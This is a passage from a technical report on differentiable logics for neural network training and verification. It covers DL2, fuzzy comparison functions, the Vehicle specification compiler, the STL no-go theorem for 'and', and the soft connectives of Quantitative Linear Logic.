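DL2 can use the same penalties to answer questions about a trained network. The parameters stay fixed, and an optimiser changes the input until the formula's penalty reaches 0, so by the theorem the input satisfies the formula. Fischer and colleagues designed a query language for this, modelled on the database language SQL, in which users name the unknown input and list the conditions on it. One example is a query for a colour image that the network classifies as a truck and that differs from a given photograph of a deer by more than 5 but less than 25 brightness levels (out of 255) in its most altered pixel value. Others are for an image that two networks classify differently, or one that leaves a particular neuron inactive.

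The deer query shows how much the wording of a formula matters. An image of 32 × 32 pixels in three colours has 3,072 values, and keeping each between 0 and 255 takes 6,144 comparisons. DL2 passes these limits directly to the optimiser, which leaves a penalty with only 11 terms. For a condition such as "the largest change is below 25", DL2 writes a separate comparison for every value, because the largest change alone would give a gradient to only one value at a time, like the minimum in Gödel logic.

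Fischer and colleagues tested 18 kinds of query on networks for five image collections, with ten instances of each and a two-minute limit. DL2 found an answer for 785 of the 830 queries that did more than run the network on a given image. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, it solved only 2 of the 30 queries that asked for a small change to a given picture. In those queries, the condition on the size of the change covers about 150,000 values. When DL2 finds no answer, an input that satisfies the query may still exist.

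### What the 2019 experiments found

In the main experiments, Fischer and colleagues trained image classifiers with and without DL2 on several "for all" properties. The robustness property required the true class to keep a probability above 0.52 when every pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, could change by up to 0.3. The Lipschitz property limited how fast the scores could change as the input changed. The similarity property contained rules like the one about trucks and dogs. The segment property required any input on the line between two images to have output probabilities between those of the two images.

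| Property | Data | Accuracy, without → with DL2 | Property satisfied, without → with DL2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | CIFAR-10 | 92.2% → 92.2% | 0% → 99.95% |
| Lipschitz | Clothing photographs | 92.8% → 81.1% | 0% → 98.6% |
| Similarity | CIFAR-10 | 91.9% → 89.0% | 50.5% → 99.4% |
| Segment | Handwritten digits | 98.3% → 97.6% | 17.6% → 42.2% |

These results come from testing rather than formal verification, and the first row can't be right as it stands. In that row, 99.95% of images are listed as satisfying the property, but the network's accuracy is only 92.2%. Each image lies inside its own box, so if the true class has a probability above 0.52 everywhere in the box, the network must classify the image itself correctly. The share of images that satisfy the property therefore can't exceed the accuracy. For nearly 8% of the images, the unaltered image was already a counterexample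 that the test missed. The robustness results for digits and clothing have the same problem. This check doesn't apply to the other properties, because they don't require a correct classification.

Two further experiments needed no inner search because their constraints had no "for all" over a region. One used CIFAR-100, a collection of images in 100 classes. The network had labels for only 20% of the training images, and another 60% served as unlabelled data. The rule about "people" and 19 similar groups raised accuracy from 45.2% to 47.4% and the share of test images that satisfied the rule from 74.8% to 90.9%.

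In the other experiment, a network had to compute the shortest distance from one vertex of a graph to each of the others without seeing any correct answers. It learned from a formula stating that the starting vertex has distance 0, no distance is negative, a step along an edge adds at most 1, and every vertex except the start is exactly one step further away than some neighbour. The mean squared error was 0.103, close to the 0.090 of a network trained on the correct answers. Always answering 1 gave an error of 0.668. The task suits DL2 because the formula consists entirely of numerical comparisons and comes close to defining the right answer.

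The inner search makes training much slower. Fischer and colleagues say that training with "for all" properties takes roughly ten times as long as ordinary training, which matches their robustness run on CIFAR-10 with seven PGD steps. With 50 steps on the handwritten digits, an epoch took 866 seconds instead of 14, about 60 times as long.

### Squeezing a comparison into [0, 1]

A fuzzy logic needs a truth degree for "y₁ ≥ y₂" before its connectives can do anything, and fuzzy logics usually have no comparison operators of their own. One solution is the ratio from the earlier "5 ≤ 3" example. Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan extend it to negative numbers, so that the truth degree of "y₁ ≥ y₂" is

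1 − max(y₂ − y₁, 0) / (|y₁| + |y₂|)

Another, from Ślusarz and colleagues, uses the hyperbolic tangent, which maps large numbers to values near 1. Their printed formula takes the absolute difference, which would penalise true comparisons too. The version they presumably intended is

1 − max(tanh(y₂ − y₁), 0)

The table gives the resulting losses, 1 minus the truth degree, for six violations of "y₁ ≥ y₂".

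| y₁ | y₂ | DL2 | Ratio | Tanh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 2.3 | 0.3 | 0.070 | 0.29 |
| 102.0 | 102.3 | 0.3 | 0.0015 | 0.29 |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.29 |
| −1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.91 |
| 20 | 21 | 1 | 0.024 | 0.76 |
| 20,000 | 21,000 | 1,000 | 0.024 | 1 |

The ratio measures violations relative to the size of the numbers, so the last two rows get the same loss. Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan consider this an advantage over DL2. In DL2, the loss for a requirement that combines a distance with a probability depends on whether we measure the distance in metres or millimetres.

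The ratio is a poor choice for logits, however. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the first three rows can describe the same prediction, but the ratio gives them losses from 0.0015 to 1. Its gradient is also zero when y₁ is negative and y₂ is positive, because y₂ − y₁ then equals |y₁| + |y₂| and the loss stays at 1 until one of the numbers changes sign. Neither problem arises if the network's outputs are probabilities, as they are in the 2024 experiments.

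The tanh version depends only on the difference, but its gradient becomes very small for large violations. The derivative has size 0.92 for a gap of 0.3 and 0.01 for a gap of 3. For a gap of 10, single-precision arithmetic rounds the loss to exactly 1. Any truth degree that depends only on the difference has this problem to some extent. The gap between two logits can grow without limit, but the truth degree can fall by at most 1 in total, so its average slope over a gap of size G is at most 1/G. DL2's penalty has slope 1 at every gap.

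Like DL2, both fuzzy versions discard the margin by which a comparison holds, because they give every true comparison the truth degree 1. A sigmoid of y₁ − y₂ would keep the margin and would exceed 0.5 exactly when y₁ > y₂, but it would never reach 1 and would be nearly flat for large gaps in either direction.

The 2024 experiments compared DL2 with the ratio on the robustness property from the start of this report, with δ = 0.1. DL2 was not the better choice, despite its steady slope. The table gives accuracy and *constraint security*, the share of test images on which a PGD attack finds no violation.

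| Training | Digits, accuracy | Digits, security | Clothing, accuracy | Clothing, security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No logical loss | 99.2% | 0.02% | 89.8% | 0.02% |
| DL2 | 93.0% | 80.8% | 79.2% | 58.1% |
| Ratio | 91.0% | 93.5% | 75.2% | 86.9% |

The ratio gave much more security but lowered accuracy by two to four points. Its derivative may explain part of this. If the output changes by d, the loss for breaking the limit of 0.1 is (d − 0.1)/(d + 0.1). The slope of this loss is 5 just above the limit and about 0.17 at d = 1, so it is steepest for the smallest violations, while DL2's slope is the same for all of them. The experiments adjusted the weight of the logical loss automatically during training, which evens out the overall strength of the two losses but not this difference in shape.

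## How does Vehicle use one specification for training and verification?

DL2 turns a formula into a training loss, but a formal verifier needs the property as a list of inequalities, usually describing a violation. If the network is part of a larger system, engineers may need the property a third time, in a proof assistant, to prove that the whole system is safe. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2025) describes writing the specification three times as the default approach. Only someone's informal judgement then ensures that the three versions agree. A reversed sign in the loss or the inequalities would mean that engineers train the network for one property and verify it for another.

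Vehicle is a specification language with a compiler. The user writes the property once, and the compiler translates it into a loss function for training, queries for a verifier called Marabou, and code for a proof assistant. The first paper, *Vehicle* (2022), covered only verifiers and proof assistants. By the time of *The Vehicle Tutorial* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2023), the compiler could also produce loss functions.

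### The robustness specification, line by line

Vehicle's *Proving Neural Network Robustness*, a tutorial chapter, specifies robustness for a network that classifies MNIST digits. These are its main lines.

| Line | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `type Image = Tensor Real [28, 28]` | An image is a 28 × 28 grid of real numbers. |
| `type Label = Index 10` | A label is a whole number from 0 to 9. |
| `@network classifier : Image -> Tensor Real [10]` | The network takes an image and returns ten scores. Its parameters stay in a separate file. |
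| `validImage x = forall i j . 0 <= x ! i ! j <= 1` | Every pixel lies between 0 and 1. The expression `x ! i ! j` picks out the pixel in row i and column j. |
| `advises x i = forall j . j != i => classifier x ! i > classifier x ! j` | The network chooses label i if i scores higher than every other label. |
| `@parameter epsilon : Real` | The user supplies ε when running the compiler. |
| `boundedByEpsilon x = forall i j . -epsilon <= x ! i ! j <= epsilon` | No entry of x is larger than ε in size. |
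| `robustAround image label = forall perturbation .` | Take any change to the image, |
| `let perturbedImage = image - perturbation in` | and apply it. |
| `boundedByEpsilon perturbation and validImage perturbedImage =>` | If the change is small and the result is still a valid image, |
| `advises perturbedImage label` | the network must choose the correct label. |
| `@dataset trainingImages : Vector Image n` | The images come from a file. A similar line loads their labels. |
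| `robust = foreach i . robustAround (trainingImages ! i) (trainingLabels ! i)` | Check each image against its own label. |

The types let the compiler reject some mistakes before training starts, such as a reference to an eleventh score or a data set with more images than labels. The last line uses `foreach` because it gives a separate result for each image. With `forall`, the user would learn only whether the network is robust around every image, which it is unlikely to be.

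The `forall` in `advises` ranges over ten labels, so the compiler can write out every case, but the `forall` in `robustAround` ranges over infinitely many perturbations and needs a verifier or a search.

### One clause as a query

If the image shows a 7, one comparison in `advises` is that 7 must score higher than 1 (y₇ > y₁).

Because verifier queries describe violations, Vehicle compiles the negation of the property. The network fails if some image in the box has y₇ ≤ y₀, or y₇ ≤ y₁, and so on through the nine wrong digits. Queries often can't contain "or", so Vehicle writes nine of them for each image. The query for the digit 1 amounts to

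lower bound ≤ xₖ ≤ upper bound for each of the 784 pixels, and y₇ ≤ y₁

With ε = 0.005, a pixel of brightness 0.5 gets the bounds 0.495 and 0.505. A black pixel gets 0 and 0.005, because `validImage` rules out negative values. If none of the nine queries has a solution, the network is robust around this image. Any solution is a counterexample, which Vehicle saves for the user.

### The same clause as a loss

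For training, the compiler separates the limits on the perturbation from the conditions on the network's scores and translates the conditions with a differentiable logic. In DL2, y₇ > y₁ becomes max(y₁ − y₇, 0), and the loss is the sum of these penalties over the nine wrong digits. If a perturbed image scores 4.1 for 7, 4.4 for 1 and less than 4.1 for every other digit, the loss is 0.3. The same image would satisfy the verification query for the digit 1.

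Vehicle passes the limits on the perturbation to a *sampler*, which searches within them for inputs that violate the specification. The default sampler in Vehicle's *Training with a specification* takes ten samples and refines them in five steps using the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of the loss's derivative with respect to that pixel. Users can replace the sampler with a more thorough search.

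### Supplying a logic

Users can also supply their own logic, as a record of 13 entries that give a number or an operation for each part of the language. The example in Vehicle's *Differentiable Logics* resembles DL2. Some of its entries are:

| Entry | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| `trueElement` | 0 |
| `falseElement` | 1,000,000 |
| `pointwiseLessEqualThan` | max(x − y, 0) |
| `pointwiseEqual` | −(max(x − y, 0) + max(y − x, 0)) |
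| `pointwiseNotEqual` | max(x − y, 0) + max(y − x, 0) |
| `pointwiseNegation` | 1/x |
| `pointwiseConjunction` | x + y |
| `pointwiseDisjunction` | x · y |
| `reduceConjunction` | the sum of all entries |

The "pointwise" operations work on grids of numbers entry by entry, and the "reduce" operations combine many numbers into one. A million stands for "false" because Vehicle doesn't yet support infinite values.

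The two entries for equality are wrong. In this logic, 0 means true and larger numbers mean less true, but "5 ≠ 5" gets 0 and "3 = 5" gets −2, which would count as better than true. Training on "x = y" with this record would push x and y apart. The compiler has no obvious way to catch this, because the record's type specifies only each operation's input and output types.

Vehicle's *Property-Driven Training*, another tutorial chapter, contains a similar error. It translates "f(0) > 2" into the loss f(0) − 2, where negative values mean true. Minimising this loss lowers f(0), which makes the property false. The loss should be 2 − f(0). People who know the subject well made these errors, which is a good argument for translating each property automatically. The errors also show that the quality of an automatic translation depends on the logic behind it.

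In 2025, Daggitt and colleagues listed five built-in logics: DL2, Gödel, product, Łukasiewicz and Yager. The current documentation lists only DL2 and a logic named after Vehicle. It is inconsistent about which is the default, so naming the logic explicitly is safest.

### The embedding gap

In the digit example, the network's inputs are pixels, so the property is easy to read. In other systems, software converts meaningful quantities into numbers that suit the network. Daggitt and colleagues give the example of a car in a crosswind on a straight road six metres wide. A network receives the current and previous sensor readings of the car's distance from the centre line and returns a change in the car's sideways velocity. The car must never leave the road while the wind speed changes by at most 1 per time step and each reading is off by at most 0.25.

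The safety proof requires the network c to satisfy the following property whenever the current reading x and the previous reading y are between −3.25 and 3.25:

|c(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25

To see why this is enough, write d for c(x, y) + 2x − y. At each step the car's position changes by its velocity plus the wind speed. If we substitute the new velocity, the earlier positions cancel and leave

next position = d + change in wind speed − 2 · (current sensor error) + previous sensor error

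The size of the right-hand side is less than 1.25 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 3, so the car is still on the road. The next reading is then within 3.25 of the centre, and the same argument works for every later step.

The network itself never receives a distance in metres. Networks learn best from inputs on a standard scale, so the software first converts each reading x to z = (x + 4)/8. On this scale, the limits of ±3.25 become 0.09375 and 0.90625. Writing z₀ for the current reading and z₁ for the previous one, the safety condition becomes

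2.75 < c + 16z₀ − 8z₁ < 5.25

A violation is any value at or below 2.75 or at or above 5.25, so Vehicle generates two queries. A road engineer could check the property in metres but would struggle to recognise it in this form.

We now have one property in metres, which the safety proof uses, and another in the network's units, which the verifier checks. We have to show that the second implies the first. Daggitt and colleagues call the lack of a practical method for this the *embedding gap*. Verifiers can't reason about arbitrary conversion software. Proof assistants can, but someone would have to write out the property in the network's units by hand, and a network may have tens of thousands of inputs.

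In Vehicle, the conversion is part of the specification. The user defines a function `normalise`, applies the network to `normalise x`, and states the property in metres. The compiler then replaces x with 8z − 4 and rearranges the inequalities until they contain only the network's own inputs and outputs. It also converts counterexamples back, so a solution with z₀ = 0.75 becomes a reading of 2 metres from the centre. *Vancomycert* (2026) uses the same technique for a network that doses the antibiotic vancomycin. It states the properties in clinical units and uses parameters for facts about the patient that the network doesn't receive, so one specification works for many patients.

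### Train, verify, retrain

In Python, the user loads the compiled loss, adds it to the ordinary loss and trains as usual. Vehicle's example code gives each loss a weight of 0.5. The user then saves the network to a file and runs the verifier on it. If verification fails, the user can retrain the network on the same specification and verify it again. Flinkow and colleagues call this cycle *continuous verification* and followed it in their 2026 experiments, using Marabou through Vehicle.

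Networks often fail the first check. For one small classifier in Vehicle's tutorial, the share of 500 clothing images that passed fell from 82.6% to zero as ε grew. A common remedy is adversarial training, which uses PGD to find the image in the box with the highest cross-entropy and trains the network on it. But this method uses a fixed definition of robustness, regardless of the specification. A loss compiled from the specification at least targets the formula that the verifier will check.

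Once a network is retrained, its earlier verification result no longer applies. Vehicle's *Verifying a specification* describes a cache that stores the queries, the results and a *hash* (a short code that changes if the file does) of every network and data file. The `validate` command recomputes the hashes and reports an error if a file has changed, or even if it has only been renamed or moved. This avoids rerunning the verifier, which can take hours or days. However, Vehicle doesn't detect changes to a network while verification is running.

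### Proofs about the whole system

In 2025, Vehicle could export specifications to only one proof assistant, Agda. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) added three more. The table shows how much compiler code each proof assistant needed and how the verified property enters the proof.

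| Proof assistant | Lines of compiler code | Form of the verified property | Checks Vehicle's cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agda | 772 | a statement backed by a call to Vehicle | yes |
| Rocq | 720 | an axiom | yes |
| Isabelle/HOL | 981 | an explicit assumption | no |
| Imandra | 862 | an axiom | no |

Vehicle's training and verification parts take about 64,000 lines, so supporting another proof assistant takes comparatively little work. The last column matters when someone retrains the network, because Isabelle/HOL and Imandra would still accept the old safety proof even if the new network breaks the property.

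The main difficulty in the translation was that some proof assistants separate Boolean values, which a program can compute, from *propositions*, which need a proof. The condition of an "if" has to be a Boolean value, but "for every x, the network's output is at least 0" has to be a proposition because the proof assistant can't compute whether it is true. People who train networks rarely know this distinction, so Vehicle leaves it out of the language. The compiler infers from the context which kind each expression must be, and if a function is used as both, it makes two copies.

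Each of the four proof assistants receives only the network's name, its type and the property that the verifier proved, not the network's parameters. A safety proof therefore depends on the Vehicle compiler being correct. Daggitt and colleagues accept this because a realistic network would be too large to represent in a proof assistant. They consider the risk of a mismatch low because the language is small.

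They proved the car's safety in all four proof assistants. The proof by induction covers every future step, whereas automatic tools that analyse a network together with its surroundings usually give guarantees only for a limited time. They also used Rocq to prove the safety of a medical device that doses vancomycin, in a model where the drug's concentration changes continuously. The network takes five measurements, including the patient's weight and current drug concentration, and returns a dose. The proof is about 1,200 lines long and, as far as they know, the first of its kind in a general-purpose proof assistant. The training data were simulated, so the example shows that the method works but not that the device is ready for patients.

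### What Vehicle can't check

Many properties that Vehicle's language can express are beyond the verifier. Marabou is the only one that Vehicle can run directly, and the documentation lists two main restrictions:

- The quantified variables must appear linearly. A condition such as x · x > 2 is not allowed, which also excludes regions defined by Euclidean distance.
- "For all" and "there exists" can't alternate. Marabou can check "for every x, f(x) ≥ 0.5" but not "for every y there is an x with f(x) = y".

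In both cases Vehicle reports an error and locates the cause, which helps because some specifications are over 300 lines long. Vehicle doesn't check whether the verifier supports the network's layers.

According to the robustness tutorial, Marabou allows only one use of the network per specification. The property |f(x) − f(x₀)| ≤ δ uses the network twice, so the user would have to compute f(x₀) beforehand and supply it as a number. Vehicle can also export queries for other verifiers in the standard VNN-LIB format. Version 2.0, which Daggitt announced in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (2025), allows queries about several networks at once, but verifiers still have to support them.

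Another limit is that Vehicle treats networks as functions on real numbers, but computers run them with rounded numbers of 4 to 32 bits. A property that holds for the ideal network by a tiny margin could fail for the deployed one. Daggitt and colleagues call this an open problem. They also note that Vehicle needs a clear definition of correct behaviour, which is often missing in language and vision tasks. For example, the robustness specification doesn't define what makes an image a 7.

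### Why the loss and the query can still disagree

Compiling the loss function and the verifier queries from one specification ensures that they use the same formula, the same ε and the same conversion of units, but a network with a low loss can still fail verification. For example, suppose the network gives an image of a 7 a score of 4.1 for both 7 and 1, and a lower score for every other digit. The example logic in Vehicle's documentation treats ">" like "≥", so the loss is 0. The specification requires 7 to score strictly higher, so the verifier would return this image as a counterexample.

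Even with stricter comparisons, the loss and the query could disagree, because the loss depends on the inputs that the sampler finds, while the query covers the whole box. The connectives can also cause disagreement. For example, Łukasiewicz logic, which was one of Vehicle's built-in options in 2025, can make an "or" fully true when both of its parts are false.

Daggitt and colleagues report proofs, checked in Agda, that the loss and the queries are "logically equivalent in some general sense". No such result can cover every logic a user might supply, as the faulty equality entries show. Capucci and colleagues, who include several of Vehicle's developers, doubt the value of DL2's theorem about a loss of exactly 0. They write that training never reaches 0 in practice, and that the theorem doesn't explain why reducing the loss should bring a network closer to satisfying the property.

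## Can one logic obey logical laws and give useful gradients?

DL2 sums the penalties for the parts of an "and", so every violated part gets a gradient, but writing a requirement twice doubles its penalty. In Gödel logic, repeating a requirement changes nothing, but only one part of an "and" gets a gradient. A result from robotics shows that no definition of "and" can have both advantages without breaking another basic law.

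### Three demands on "and"

A(a, b) denotes the value of "a and b", where higher values are truer. Two of the demands are laws of classical logic: idempotence, A(a, a) = a, and associativity, A(a, A(b, c)) = A(A(a, b), c).

The third demand, shadow-lifting, comes from *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks* (Varnai and Dimarogonas, 2020). The paper uses Signal Temporal Logic (STL), in which engineers write requirements on quantities that change over time, such as "within ten seconds, the robot reaches the door". A *robustness metric* turns such a requirement into a number that is negative when the requirement fails and at least 0 when it holds.

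The traditional metric uses the minimum for "and". Suppose a robot has to reach two targets and misses each by one metre, so both values are −1. If the next attempt misses the first target by only half a metre, the minimum is still −1 and doesn't reflect the progress. Varnai and Dimarogonas call this the shadowing problem. Their learning algorithm tries random variations of a controller and compares the scores, so shadowing hinders learning even without gradients.

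Their exact definition concerns an "and" of M parts, A_M. It is shadow-lifting if, for every ρ ≠ 0 and every part i,

∂A_M/∂ρᵢ > 0 at the point where ρ₁ = … = ρ_M = ρ

So improving one part must help when all the parts are tied, but the definition requires nothing at other points. Later papers often use the name for a stronger property. Flinkow and colleagues, for example, use it for connectives that are strictly increasing everywhere.

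The definition has to exclude ρ = 0. Suppose A is continuous, positive when the "and" is true and negative when it is false. For any positive b, A(a, b) is then positive when a is just above 0 and negative when a is just below it, so A(0, b) = 0. Raising b from 0 therefore leaves A(0, b) unchanged. Varnai and Dimarogonas use this argument to prove that no "and" can have the right sign, be idempotent and be smooth everywhere.

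### The no-go theorem

No "and" can be idempotent, associative and shadow-lifting. The proof is shortest for the stronger reading, in which A is strictly increasing in each input. Associativity and idempotence give

A(a, A(a, b)) = A(A(a, a), b) = A(a, b)

A strictly increasing function never takes the same value twice. Since A(a, ·) has the same value at A(a, b) and at b, A(a, b) = b. The same argument applied to A(·, b) gives A(a, b) = a. So any two values a and b would have to be equal, which is a contradiction.

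The original definition, which covers only ties, needs a slightly different proof. Assume that A is differentiable where its inputs are equal. Fix a, and let g(b) = A(a, b). Then g(a) = a by idempotence, and g(g(b)) = g(b) by the equation above. Differentiating at b = a gives g′(a)² = g′(a), so the derivative is either 0 or 1, and the same holds for the other input. Idempotence also means that raising both inputs by a small ε raises the result by ε, so the two derivatives add up to 1. One of them is therefore 0, so A is not shadow-lifting.

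Varnai and Dimarogonas state the result as a remark and support it with an example. The example compares the values 1, 1 and 1 + ε with 1, 1 + ε and 1 + ε. If the "and" operator A is idempotent and associative, both triples get the same score, A(1, 1 + ε), although the second should score higher because two of its values have improved instead of one.

Any two of the three demands are compatible. Gödel logic gives up shadow-lifting, while product logic and DL2 give up idempotence.

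### Giving up associativity

Varnai and Dimarogonas chose to sacrifice associativity. Let m be the smallest of the values a₁, …, a_M, and let dᵢ = (aᵢ − m)/m be the deviation of part i relative to m. Their "and" is

- Σ aᵢ · e^(−νdᵢ) / Σ e^(−νdᵢ) if m > 0,
- m · Σ e^((1+ν)dᵢ) / Σ e^(νdᵢ) if m < 0,
- 0 if m = 0,

where ν is a positive constant. When every part holds, this is a weighted average in which the lowest values count most. The sign is always that of the minimum, and M equal values return that value. At a tie each part has derivative 1/M, which Varnai and Dimarogonas show is the only possibility for a smooth "and" that is idempotent and treats its parts alike.

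The result now depends on how the values are grouped. With ν = 2, combining 1, 1 and 2 all at once gives 1.06. Combining the two 1s first gives 1.12, and combining a 1 and the 2 first gives 1.05. The "and" therefore has to take all its parts together, and adding brackets to a specification changes the loss.

The connective has a more serious problem when its parts have different values, and the definition of shadow-lifting doesn't rule it out. Again with ν = 2, suppose one part has value −1 and we improve the other.

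| Second part | Value of "and" |
|---|---|
| −1 | −1 |
| −0.5 | −0.894 |
| 0 | −0.925 |
| 0.5 | −0.963 |

Improving the second part helps until its value reaches about −0.48. Beyond that the derivative is negative, so gradient steps would push a nearly satisfied requirement back towards violation. The same happens when both parts hold. With the first part at 1, raising the second from 1.64 to 3 lowers the result from 1.14 to 1.04. Flinkow and colleagues found that this connective's gradient deviates quite strongly from that of a hard maximum, which serves as "and" when lower values are truer.

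In 2026, Affeldt and colleagues formally proved that the connective converges to the minimum as ν grows. In that limit, it becomes associative but is no longer shadow-lifting.

### Comparing the logics in one language

These logics were hard to compare while each had its own syntax. DL2 handled "for all" outside the language, fuzzy logics had no vectors or networks, and STL needed an "and" with any number of parts. Ślusarz and colleagues proposed a common language, the Logic of Differentiable Logics. A user writes a formula once, and separate definitions for each logic determine what "and", "not" or "≤" becomes. Like Vehicle's specification language, the common language uses types to catch some mistakes.

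Affeldt and colleagues then rebuilt the core of this language, without quantifiers, in the proof assistant Rocq (formerly Coq). The table combines the properties they checked in 2024 with the behaviour of each gradient. The Yager row assumes an exponent above 1.

| Logic | Idempotent | Associative | Sound | Shadow-lifting | Gradient of "and" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | yes | yes | yes | no | reaches only the lowest input |
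| Łukasiewicz | no | yes | no | no | equal for all inputs, or zero |
| Yager | no | yes | no | no | largest for the lowest input, or zero |
| Product | no | yes | yes | yes | for each input, the product of the others |
| DL2 | no | yes | without "not" | yes | equal for all violated parts |
| STL | yes | no | without "not" | yes | equal at ties, sometimes negative elsewhere |

For STL, "sound" means that a value of at least 0 implies the formula is true and a negative value implies it is false. Negation breaks this at 0, because the true statement "3 = 3" and its negation both have value 0 and would both count as true. Affeldt and colleagues also considered reserving +∞ for "true" and −∞ for "false", as fuzzy logics reserve 1 and 0. Soundness is then easy to prove but vacuous, because no comparison of real numbers has either value.

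The formal proofs exposed several errors in earlier pen-and-paper work, besides the mistaken soundness proof for Yager logic. One concerned comparisons in fuzzy logics. The researchers had assumed that their formulas always returned a number between 0 and 1, but applying the ratio formula for positive numbers to "3 ≤ −1" gives 1 − 4/2 = −1. The corrected definition sets negative values to 0.

The proof that the STL connective is shadow-lifting also had a gap, because Varnai and Dimarogonas had sketched it only for positive values. The negative case requires L'Hôpital's rule, which gives the limit of a fraction whose top and bottom both approach 0. Rocq's analysis library didn't contain the rule, so Affeldt and colleagues proved it first. The derivative in the negative case is also 1/M, so the original claim was correct.

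In the 2026 version, Affeldt and colleagues add the criterion that a logic should have a sound *sequent calculus*, a set of rules for building proofs step by step. They give a new calculus for DL2 and argue that STL with finite ν is unlikely to have a sound one. By their criteria, product logic and DL2 come closest to satisfying both logicians and engineers.

### A soft maximum in place of "and"

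Quantitative Linear Logic, which Capucci and colleagues developed, also gives up idempotence, but only by a small amount that the user can set. It builds on linear logic, which Jean-Yves Girard introduced in the late 1980s. Linear logic already has an "and" that isn't idempotent, because it treats assumptions as resources. Having five euros, for example, is not the same as having five euros twice.

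Values in this logic are losses that range from −∞ to +∞, and lower means truer. A formula counts as satisfied if its value is 0 or less. If A has value a, then "not A" has value −a. The comparison "s ≤ t" has value s − t, so this logic, unlike DL2, keeps the margin by which a comparison holds.

Linear logic has two kinds of "and". Plain addition combines independent statements. The other kind is normally the maximum of the losses, and its "or" is the minimum. Capucci and colleagues replace these with smooth versions:

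soft "and" = (1/p) · log(e^(pa) + e^(pb))

soft "or" = −(1/p) · log(e^(−pa) + e^(−pb))

(The 2026 papers by Capucci's and Flinkow's groups use the symbols ∩ and ∪ the opposite way round in these definitions.) The number p > 0 is the *hardness*, and as it grows the two connectives approach the maximum and the minimum. Both are associative. Their derivatives with respect to a are

- e^(pa) / (e^(pa) + e^(pb)) for soft "and",
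- e^(pb) / (e^(pa) + e^(pb)) for soft "or".

Both partial derivatives are positive at every finite point, so the connectives are also shadow-lifting in the strong sense. For soft "and", the derivative is larger for the more violated part. For soft "or", it is larger for the part closer to being true.

Suppose a network scores the true class 2.3 and two others 2.0 and 1.0. The comparisons "the true class scores at least as high" have values −0.3 and −1.3. With p = 5, the soft "and" gives −0.299, and its derivatives with respect to those values are 0.993 and 0.007. Training therefore keeps widening the narrower margin, whereas DL2's penalty is already 0 and has no gradient.

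Capucci and colleagues chose these operations because machine learning already uses them. The connection is very close for classifiers. If class c is correct and the scores are y₁, …, yₙ, cross-entropy equals

log(e^(y₁ − y_c) + … + e^(yₙ − y_c))

Cross-entropy is soft "and" with p = 1, applied to the comparisons "y_c ≥ yⱼ" for every class j, including c itself. If L is the same expression without the term for class c, then cross-entropy is log(1 + e^L). Training for robustness with p = 1 is therefore close to ordinary adversarial training.

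The term for class c does change the gradient. Flinkow and colleagues write that gradients should decrease as a constraint becomes satisfied, without vanishing. However, the derivatives of soft "and" always add up to 1, so an image that satisfies its property by a wide margin gets as strong a total gradient as one that violates it. Within that total, a satisfied part gets a smaller share than a violated one. Cross-entropy behaves as they describe, because the derivative of log(1 + e^L) falls towards 0 as L becomes more negative.

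### The price of softness

By the no-go theorem, something has to give. Combining a with itself yields

(1/p) · log(2e^(pa)) = a + (log 2)/p

so soft "and" misses idempotence by (log 2)/p, whatever the value of a. DL2's error is a itself, since its "and" turns a into 2a. In general, soft "and" of n parts is between the largest loss and the largest loss plus (log n)/p. Soft "or" is between the smallest loss minus (log n)/p and the smallest loss.

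As in product logic, the errors go in opposite directions. Soft "and" can raise a false alarm, and soft "or" can give false assurance. Suppose both parts of an "or" are violated by 0.1. With p = 2, the value is

0.1 − (log 2)/2 ≈ −0.25

which reads as satisfied although neither part holds. For this formula p would have to exceed 6.9 to give the right sign. But a higher p makes the gradient more like that of Gödel logic, as the last column shows for an "and" whose parts differ by 0.5.

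| p | Idempotence error | "Or" of two violations of 0.1 | Derivative for the less violated part of "and" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | −0.59 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.35 | −0.25 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.14 | −0.04 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.007 |
| 20 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.00005 |

At p = 20 the connective is still shadow-lifting on paper, but the less violated part gets almost no signal.

The right p also depends on the scale of the network's scores. Multiplying every loss by 10 has the same effect on the balance between parts as multiplying p by 10. Capucci and colleagues prove that all finite values of p give the same structure up to this rescaling, so choosing p amounts to choosing a unit. The STL connective avoids this dependence because it divides deviations by the smallest value.

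A stricter cut-off avoids counting a violated formula as satisfied. For an "or" of n comparisons, a value below −(log n)/p guarantees that at least one of them holds. In a nested formula, these margins add up from level to level, because adding a constant to every input of soft "and" or soft "or" adds the same constant to the result. Flinkow and colleagues say they don't prove rigorous bounds between the loss and crisp satisfaction, but this simple bound holds at a single input for formulas with "not" only in front of comparisons.

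They prove that the hard version, with p = ∞, is sound, meaning that a formula is true exactly when its value is at most 0. This result is weaker than it seems because their definition of "true" itself depends on the values for negation and implication. "Not A" counts as true when the value of A is at least 0, so at exactly 0 both A and "not A" are true. "If A, then C" has value c − a and counts as true when c ≤ a. If A has value −3 and C has value −1, the rule has value 2 and counts as false, although both of its parts are true. This form of implication works well for comparing two scores, but a rule such as "if it is a raven, then it is black" is safer written as "not A, or C".

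### What the adequacy theorem covers

Unlike DL2's theorem, the one that Capucci and colleagues prove gives meaning to every value of the loss. They define the degree to which a network satisfies a formula φ at an input x as e^(−loss). A loss of 0 gives degree 1, a loss of 0.3 gives 0.74, and negative losses give degrees above 1. Their adequacy theorem then states that, for every p,

e^(−loss of φ at x) = provability of φ from the network's outputs at x

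Proofs in this logic start from axioms that record the network's outputs at x, each with a numerical strength, and every rule specifies how to combine the strengths of its premises. The provability of a formula is the strength of its strongest proof. Proving "A or B" requires proofs of both A and B. If their strengths are u and v, the result has strength (uᵖ + vᵖ)^(1/p).

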